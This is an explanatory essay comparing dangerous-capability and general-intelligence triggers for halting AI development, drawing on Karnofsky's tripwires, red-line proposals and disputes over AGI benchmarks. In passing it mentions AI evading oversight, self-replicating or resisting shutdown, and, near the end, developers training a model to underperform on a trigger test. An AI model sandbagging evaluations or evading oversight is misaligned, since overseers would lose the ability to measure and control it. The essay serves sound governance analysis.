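# Should halts on AI development be triggered by dangerous capabilities or by general intelligence? What the record of passed intelligence tests shows

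## Halt triggers and the two kinds in dispute

A halt trigger is a condition that AI developers or governments set in advance, committing themselves to stop or pause AI development if an AI system meets it. They set it early so that they have time to prepare and others can hold them to it. No treaty contains such a trigger yet, but legislators have begun to draft bills with a similar aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom against AI that far exceeds human ability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would also pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

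People who favour a halt disagree about what should trigger it. Some propose dangerous-capability triggers, each of which fires when a system can do one specified harmful thing, such as help a novice make a weapon. Others propose a generality trigger, which fires when a system reaches a stated level of broad ability, human-like or superhuman, regardless of how people use it.

### The four parts of a trigger

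A workable halt trigger needs a condition, a test, a body that judges and a response. For example, people might worry that a company's new AI model could walk a novice through making a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, worked through much the same case in a September 2024 primer.

The condition describes what the system must be able to do before the rule applies. In Karnofsky's version, the model must be able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Somebody has to decide how large a chance is "substantial", and a higher figure delays the trigger.

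To test whether the model meets the condition, researchers use a capability evaluation, or "eval", which checks whether a model can perform a given task, dangerous or useful. The ideal experiment here would give novices the model, basic equipment and an instruction to build the weapon, and compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but evaluators can ask novices to do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism or, far more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology.

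Most evaluations at the time of Karnofsky's primer were cheap ones, which are mainly useful for ruling a capability out. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may still fall far short. Evaluators may also miss an ability because they prompt the model clumsily, or overestimate one because the model has memorised similar questions. For these reasons, some companies build in a buffer by acting when a model comes near the condition, without waiting for proof that it has met it.

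Somebody must then read the results and declare whether the model has met the condition. Under the voluntary policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023, each company does this for its own models. A government institute, an outside auditor or, under a treaty, an international inspectorate could do it instead.

The response is what the company or the state must do next, and it can be fairly mild. In Karnofsky's example, the company must prevent users from coaxing weapons advice out of the model. It must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. A company that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Only that pause makes the arrangement a halt trigger in the full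 sense. A complete rule would also state what ends the halt.

### Triggers based on dangerous capabilities

Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024) extended the weapons case to six capabilities. He calls them tripwires and pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest evaluations that developers could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the capability in the real world. But developers would have no practical way left to check, so Karnofsky argues that they should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

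| Tripwire capability | Demanding test that Karnofsky sketches |
|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert with a college education well enough for a substantial chance of success | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, with and without the model |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons: lifting several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that ordinarily take top specialists |
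| Cyber operations: lifting a moderately resourced state programme to par with the top intelligence services | Operators of that middling level use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Software vulnerabilities: dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, previously unknown flaws | Professional researchers use the model, and evaluators check whether they find and exploit flaws faster |
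| Persuasion: dramatically raising the effect that professional persuaders get per dollar | Persuasion experts pit the model against traditional methods in a randomised trial |
| AI research and development: doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress compared with 2022–2024 | The model attempts tasks from real research jobs, and developers watch for faster progress in AI generally |

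In choosing these six, Karnofsky looked for threats that, without precautions, would have a real chance of costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of costing more than $10 billion. He also wanted capabilities that might emerge fairly soon and that cheap safeguards would not neutralise. He says the estimates behind the list are rough, and he thinks the case for the two cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. He discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest through her in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

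The research tripwire differs from the rest because AI that could do the work of AI researchers might quickly produce better AI, with dangers across many fields at once, whereas help with a weapon is a single harm. Karnofsky also treats it as an indicator of general problem-solving ability. Some of the further tripwires he considers but does not develop are for general abilities such as planning, coordination and evading oversight, so even his list of specific dangers is partly about general ability.

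The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* takes a similar approach in diplomacy. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the call, which its organisers launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures have since signed it, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on a specific AI use or behaviour that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. They give examples but endorse no particular line, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats.

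Some of the examples restrict what people may do with AI, such as handing it the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, and these come closer to halt triggers. The example on weapons of mass destruction would forbid only the deployment of systems that help to develop such weapons. It would keep the company in our example from releasing its new model, but the company could still train a stronger one. Other examples would forbid both developing and deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down after losing control of them. The organisers also cite an OpenAI policy that includes an explicit halt. For models above a critical level of cyberattack capability, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

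The organisers suggest that the judging body be international and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Alongside it, national regulators would license systems and penalise violations. The organisers argue for starting with red lines on political grounds, calling them the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, because even rivals share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders.

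### Triggers based on general ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing and planning. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition would change when a halt is triggered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as human-level performance across all cognitive domains. A system with one weakness could count as AGI under the usual definition but not under this one. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks.

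The main proposals for a generality trigger set it at superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* dates from October 2025 and has 71,390 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement gives conditions for ending the halt, which many proposals leave open, but it does not specify a test for superintelligence or who would judge whether a system meets it.

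The definition is not in the sentence itself, and its wording varies slightly. The institute's introduction to the statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, writes "most" cognitive tasks, a lower threshold that a system would reach sooner. Hardin also quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell also signed the call for red lines, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, so supporting one kind of trigger need not mean opposing the other.

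Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the non-profit ControlAI, made a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026). He defines superintelligence by what it could do to people, as "swarms of fully autonomous AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity" that no human could control. He wants each country to ban its development at home and then seek bilateral agreements with others, backed by credible deterrence. He rejects a global regulator. He would allow work on AI for defence, science and economic competitiveness to continue. He also rejects proposals merely to slow the whole field down, because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same danger.

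Miotti had explained in June why he thinks narrower measures are not enough. His essay in the magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, described how the US government had responded to one model's cyberattack abilities with export controls and voluntary reviews before release. He argued that officials were "missing the bigger picture" because leading companies were trying to build fully autonomous systems that could overpower a country's security institutions.

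Under a rule of this kind, the laboratory trial with novices would not settle whether the company with the new model had to halt, since a model might be useless to a would-be weapon-maker and still outperform people at nearly everything else. A specialised biology model might also give dangerous help without being close to general intelligence. The timing differs too, because a ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before any superintelligence exists. Somebody must therefore judge from today's models how close the next one would come. Miotti names no test for this, though he would verify compliance through Western countries' control over advanced chips and computing power.

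Many draft treaties, including the one by Scher and colleagues, likewise rely on a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation that a developer may use to train a model. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can locate and monitor, so rival states could check on one another without first agreeing about what a model can do. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds but expect measurable capability thresholds to need significant further work.

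### The dispute

AI systems have passed one test after another that people once took as signs of general intelligence, yet experts still disagree about whether it has arrived. A trigger for a halt works only if the parties to an agreement accept that a system has met its condition, and companies and states that stand to lose from a halt have a motive to deny it. Some people therefore argue that if a treaty's trigger were general intelligence, or something beyond it, its members would dispute whether the condition had been met while development continued.

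By comparison, evaluators seem able to determine whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. An international halt should therefore depend on specific hazards. The two that come up most are weapons uplift, the increase in a person's chance of making a weapon when they use an AI system, and research automation, in which AI does AI research and could speed up AI progress. Karnofsky argues in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment that people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can both accept a commitment that requires little beyond testing until a model comes close to having it.

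Others reply that a list of hazards covers only what its writers thought of. Karnofsky calls his list "not exhaustive", and the World Economic Forum (2025) gives self-replication and breaking into computer systems as examples of red lines but adds that such lines are "not intended to be exhaustive". Suppose that the company's new model fails the weapons trial and every other trial on the list, yet can plan and carry out long projects in many different fields. No dangerous-capability trigger fires, and the company carries on. The model, or someone using it, might then cause severe harm in a way that no trigger covers. People who make this reply conclude that a halt must depend at least partly on how capable a system is overall, because the dangers of a broadly capable system are the hardest to list in advance.

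## Intelligence tests that AI has passed, and why agreement did not follow

An intelligence test for AI is any test or benchmark that someone offers as a sign of general intelligence. The oldest is the Turing test, and one of the most closely watched in recent years is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games. AI systems have passed the Turing test and, under some conditions, matched people on the latest version of ARC-AGI. Each result started an argument about what the test had measured. If a treaty had tied its general-intelligence trigger to either test, its members would already have had to decide whether to halt.

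### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing meant the game as a very general measure of intelligence, since an interrogator can ask about almost any subject that people can discuss in writing.

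Turing left the details of his test vague, so later researchers have had to choose their own pass mark. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023), cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in a public online version. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, about the rate expected from random guessing. They correctly identified human participants as human in 66% of games, and Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4 had fallen short of the human participants.

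A later study followed Turing's design more closely. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator spent up to five minutes messaging a person and an AI system side by side, then decided which was the person. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. A system would pass if the share of rounds in which interrogators judged it to be the person was not significantly below 50%, the rate expected by chance.

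| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with a persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check that interrogators were paying attention. The persona was a set of instructions to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who knew internet culture, used slang and kept replies short. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human in 185 of its 254 games, significantly more often than the real person was. Without it, the same model won barely a third. Jones and Bergen think the need for a persona matters little, because a developer could train a model to behave that way by default. But it would be a considerable problem for anyone enforcing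 a halt trigger, since the same model would pass or fail depending on a page of instructions.

The interrogators' questions also suggest that the test measured something other than intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human for *not* knowing something, so a model could lose by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is fundamentally "a test of humanlikeness". They suggest longer conversations and expert judges. *AGI considered harmful*, an online essay, likewise asks for a version with no time limit and judges who know the weaknesses of language models.

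### ARC-AGI, versions 1 and 2

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, rather than how well it performs a familiar one. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. Every puzzle is different, which limits the value of memorising old ones, and none requires more than basic notions such as objects and geometry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

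For five years the puzzles were far harder for AI than for people. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of them by brute-force search, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% during a single contest. The organisers had offered a grand prize for passing 85%. Nobody won it, which they took as strong evidence that no solution yet existed.

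Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came next. The foundation credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with the first real signs of fluid reasoning on the puzzles. As of March 2026, models that answered without reasoning at length first still did poorly on version 1.

Version 2 appeared in March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but required longer chains of reasoning, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports higher scores for commercial systems. It lists 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 54%, at $30 per puzzle, for a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

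By then developers had a reason to care about their ARC-AGI scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported them in the public documentation for their models in 2025. In its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected an earlier statement and disclosed that it had trained the model on version 1's public test puzzles as well as the public training puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate set that Anthropic had not trained on, so this was not cheating in the ordinary sense. But practice on many similar puzzles can still reduce a model's need to work out new ones from scratch.

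The foundation came to believe that this had happened with leading models on both versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Gemini 3. ARC-AGI files represent each colour by a number, and the model matched the numbers to the correct colours although the prompt gave neither the code nor the name of the test. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, though we can't tell from it how much of the score came from familiarity. The foundation still sees the progress on both versions as a sign that AI reasoning has really advanced.

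### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win, over several increasingly difficult levels.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a strong but representative human tester finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI system that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. To beat the test, a system must at least match human efficiency, averaged across the private set of games, which it has never seen.

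According to the foundation, people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester's efficiency score was 48%, so "human level" on this test is a fairly high bar.

At release, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness shows the model the current state of the game, passes back the model's chosen action, and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

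The foundation at first excluded harnesses from its official results because it believed an AGI would not need help designed for a particular task. In its own trials, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had built around a few of the games, and went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence behind the higher score came from the people who built the harness.

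OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the foundation's generic set-up was distorting the results. The set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, a technique it calls compaction. With these changes, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses these general settings in its own products, so they differ from a harness built around particular games.

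When Astra appeared in September, the foundation tested it both ways and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps between actions | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every developer | Notes that the model chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, using features OpenAI designed | Its private reasoning, with compaction of long conversations | 99.9% |

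The memory features mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% through OpenAI's adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result on the Standard harness. The article also corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which had circulated widely, including in the outlet's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the two scores are not from the same test.

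Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the adapter is closer to how customers use the model. ARC Prize now reports both, though it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. If a treaty had set its trigger at 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, Astra would have been above the trigger or far below it depending on the harness, and OpenAI could have cited whichever official score it preferred.

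ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone. Through the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize also says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said when it launched version 3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real situations often lack.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

Others have been more willing to call a model AGI. On 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he thought it was AGI, "seriously", in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He dismissed benchmarks and invited readers to ask the model lots of questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes a post he wrote soon after, in which he said he did not mind if people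 declined to call o3 AGI, provided they admitted that it beat humans on a vast array of topics.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). *AGI considered harmful* objected more specifically that o3 could not plan and carry out the work of a journalist or a paralegal with only the supervision a person would need. The business professor Ethan Mollick took a position in between. He suggests the term "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others (quoted in Willison, 2025).

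A similar exchange followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of an AI takeover, reports in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the policy writer Dean Ball claimed the model was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed because Opus 4.5 still could not do various useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

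Cotra did not think the label was worth much argument, though, and proposed a different milestone. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would have to run power plants, mines and chip factories as well as write software. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects many people who say that AGI is already here to find this forecast absurd. If she is right about them, people who agree that AGI has arrived may still disagree enormously about what AI can do.

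In February 2026 the claim reached the journal Nature. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered their own question with yes. The opening of their comment, which Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces, cites GPT-4.5's 73% in the Turing test. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they rely on no single test. They set out three levels of evidence:

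- conversation and basic literacy, as in the Turing test;
- expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields;
- revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They say leading models meet the first two, and they do not require the last because few humans meet it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist.

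They also accuse doubters of retreating after each success. The reading notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quote them calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. The distinction matters for a trigger because a system could be intelligent in a general way, as a child is, and still fall well short of people across most cognitive tasks.

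Later that month, *AGI is here*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, made the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It applied the standard its author would have given in 2018, which included novel reasoning and original plans. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd applied the most prominent current definitions and answered no, because AI was still worse than almost all humans at some cognitive tasks.

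The September 2026 claims came from people with more influence over the industry. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman described Astra's release as the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived".

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared four days later. The society, which has its own research conference and journal, noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, so it compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. It found relevant evidence on several dimensions of intelligence but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. For Turing-style conversation, it had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against combining the achievements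 of different systems. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem, but an unreleased model more capable than Astra had produced it. Overall, the society found that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that Astra would surely fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definition because somebody has to decide which work counts as "economically valuable". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, sided with Huang and Brockman, but only for the lowest stage of a definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. It conceded that what Astra learned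 in the ARC-AGI games disappeared at the end of each run.

### An attempt at a measurable definition

Almost a year before the dispute over Astra, a large group tried to prevent arguments of this kind. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree on much else.

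To turn the definition into a score, Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory of human intelligence that draws on more than a century of statistical work on test results. The theory divides cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They selected ten broad abilities, adapted tests that psychologists use on people, and gave each ability 10 points out of 100. By their definition, a system that scores 100% is AGI.

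| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

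GPT-5 scored full marks in two abilities but zero in long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience. Developers often work around this by giving a model a very long text to read before each task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. By that argument, a harness that stores a model's notes and earlier reasoning would not show that the model has long-term memory.

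The framework is far more precise than Cowen's "I know it when I see it", but it still leaves room for dispute. Its equal weights are one choice among many. A system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. The weights would matter a great deal for a trigger set below 100% to give early warning, but not for one at exactly 100%, which would require full marks in everything.

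Grading is harder to settle. People grade many of the tasks by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which evaluates rival definitions of AGI, credits the approach with taking its list of abilities from a theory that the approach's proponents cannot revise at will. But it finds that they can still choose how to adapt human tests to machines, what memory to allow and how to combine the results. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted.

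Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat their score as a measure of danger. They define "Pandemic AI", "Cyberwarfare AI" and several other kinds separately, and say that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI and others after it.

### Three causes of disagreement

In each case, people disagreed after the result for one or more of three reasons: the test was a poor proxy for general intelligence, people used the term to mean different things, or someone benefited from where the threshold was set.

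The Turing test is the clearest example of a poor proxy. GPT-4.5 met a criterion that the researchers had fixed in advance, and almost nobody disputes the numbers, but they show only that the model could pass for a person in a five-minute chat. On ARC-AGI versions 1 and 2, training on similar puzzles probably raised scores by an unknown amount. Version 3 guards against this by making its private games different from the public ones, but it covers a narrow kind of task and its results vary with the harness. Better tests can reduce all of these problems, though each improvement so far has also produced a new pass mark. The foundation openly accepts this and calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target".

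ARC Prize had stated in advance that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its response to Astra was therefore not an example of moving the goalposts, which Chen and colleagues accuse doubters of doing.

The dispute between Ball and Cotra is largely about meaning. A system could meet OpenAI's definition by doing most economically valuable work, yet fail that of Hendrycks and colleagues because it lacks some ability that nearly every adult has. ARC Prize's standard is the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a human can, and OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used a figure of $100 billion in profit. The replies to the Nature comment and to *AGI is here* are also mostly about meaning, as is Forrester's verdict on Astra. The dispute over Cowen's claim is only partly about meaning. He did not insist on a strict definition, but his critics also disputed what o3 could do, which no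 definition would have resolved.

A treaty could in principle remove the ambiguity by defining the term and keeping to that definition. Current usage is far from that, since neither Brockman nor Huang said what he meant by the term.

Self-interest is easiest to see in Huang's case. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again, again* (2026) notes that this was his second such announcement of the year and that he seemed to be trying to sell more chips. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang's post credited Astra's success to training on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia makes. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised 400,000 more processors in the same post. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.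 Brockman also had a product to promote, but there is no direct evidence that he or Huang said something he did not believe.

Companies can also gain by playing the term down. Enlightened Spectator, citing Fortune, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super-useful term" in the summer of 2025. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, described such talk as a way to "steer clear of regulation" while building ever more powerful models. Tegmark has his own stake in the debate because his institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Cotra avoids the term for reasons unrelated to regulation. Still, a company that announces AGI today attracts customers and attention, and if AGI triggered a halt, it would have a reason not to announce it.

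## The argument from the test record to dangerous-capability triggers

The argument that runs from passed intelligence tests to dangerous-capability triggers has five steps:

1. AI systems keep meeting the markers that people set for general intelligence.
2. Each time, people dispute what the result means.
3. A halt works only if the parties to it accept that a system has met its condition.
4. People can establish a specific hazard, such as help with a weapon, with less dispute.
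5. A halt should therefore depend on specific hazards.

I reconstructed this numbered version from writers who each defend part of it. The first two steps appear in Huxiu's *欢迎来到AGI时代，但关机键在哪里？* (2026) ("Welcome to the AGI era, but where is the off switch?"), an essay from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer. The essayist recalls that people treated chess as a mark of high intelligence until a machine won, then decided that winning had only taken clever search. People later discounted Go and the bar and medical exams in the same way. The essayist concludes that people need better ways to control AI and shut it down, but does not propose hazard triggers. A lawyer who wrote about AGI bans in September 2025 defends something close to the last three steps, without mentioning the test record. The link between the record and the conclusion therefore most needs checking.

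### Markers met and meanings disputed

AI systems have clearly met many individual markers. They have done less well on the broadest definitions, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. The record is also somewhat selective. Researchers retire a test once AI passes it, so any list of famous old tests will look like an unbroken run of successes.

The disputes so far have been about human-level ability, whereas the main proposals for a generality trigger set it at superintelligence. People might agree quickly about a system that outperformed everyone at nearly everything, but officials enforcing a ban would have to judge earlier systems near human level, the level already in dispute.

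Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest one reason why the disagreement persists. In a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they guess that people who ask whether a model is close to AGI have different kinds of work in mind. The gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly by kind of work. They noted that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task most people find easy. Someone thinking about software and someone thinking about travel could therefore disagree about whether the same model is close to AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, further test results will not settle the disagreement.

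### Whether a treaty could name a score

The third step is true in a sense, but it supports less than it seems to. People have disputed what the ARC-AGI results meant, but almost nobody has disputed the scores. A treaty could name a test, a version, a harness and a score without using the word "intelligence", and its members would only have to agree that a system had reached that score.

At least one campaign has proposed something like this, according to a reader who replied to the lawyer's essay. The proposal would ban training any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or has an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The first two criteria limit the size of the model and of its training, and the third is a numerical generality trigger.

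The reader admits that the limits could be wrong in either direction. Superintelligence might take 100 times that scale, or better algorithms might let somebody train it on a desktop computer. The exam limit also applies to an expected score, so somebody would have to predict the score before training began, and developers and inspectors might well disagree.

If the trigger is a fixed score, members have to decide during the negotiation which score is too dangerous to allow. That is probably a better time to argue about it, because nobody yet has a finished model to protect. But developers, who now want high benchmark scores, would then want to stay just below the limit. A company could leave out training that raises the score, or train the model to underperform on the test, and still end up with a broadly capable system. If members replaced the test to prevent this, they would also have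 to negotiate a new score.

Parties can also accept a judge's verdict in advance without agreeing about the concept, as people do when they take a contract dispute to arbitration. Microsoft and OpenAI set out to do this with AGI.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI included a legally binding condition about general intelligence. Reaching AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, but it would not have halted development. Even so, the companies, like the drafters of a treaty, had to work out how to decide whether AGI had arrived.

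The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI said in 2023 that the six members of its non-profit board would decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI. The original aim was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder.

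The definition left a great deal to the board, and the companies later added a more concrete criterion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information on an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder notes that OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit is far easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but a system could be extremely capable, or extremely dangerous, while its owner lost money. And because the agreement referred to systems *able* to generate the profits, someone might still have had to forecast them.

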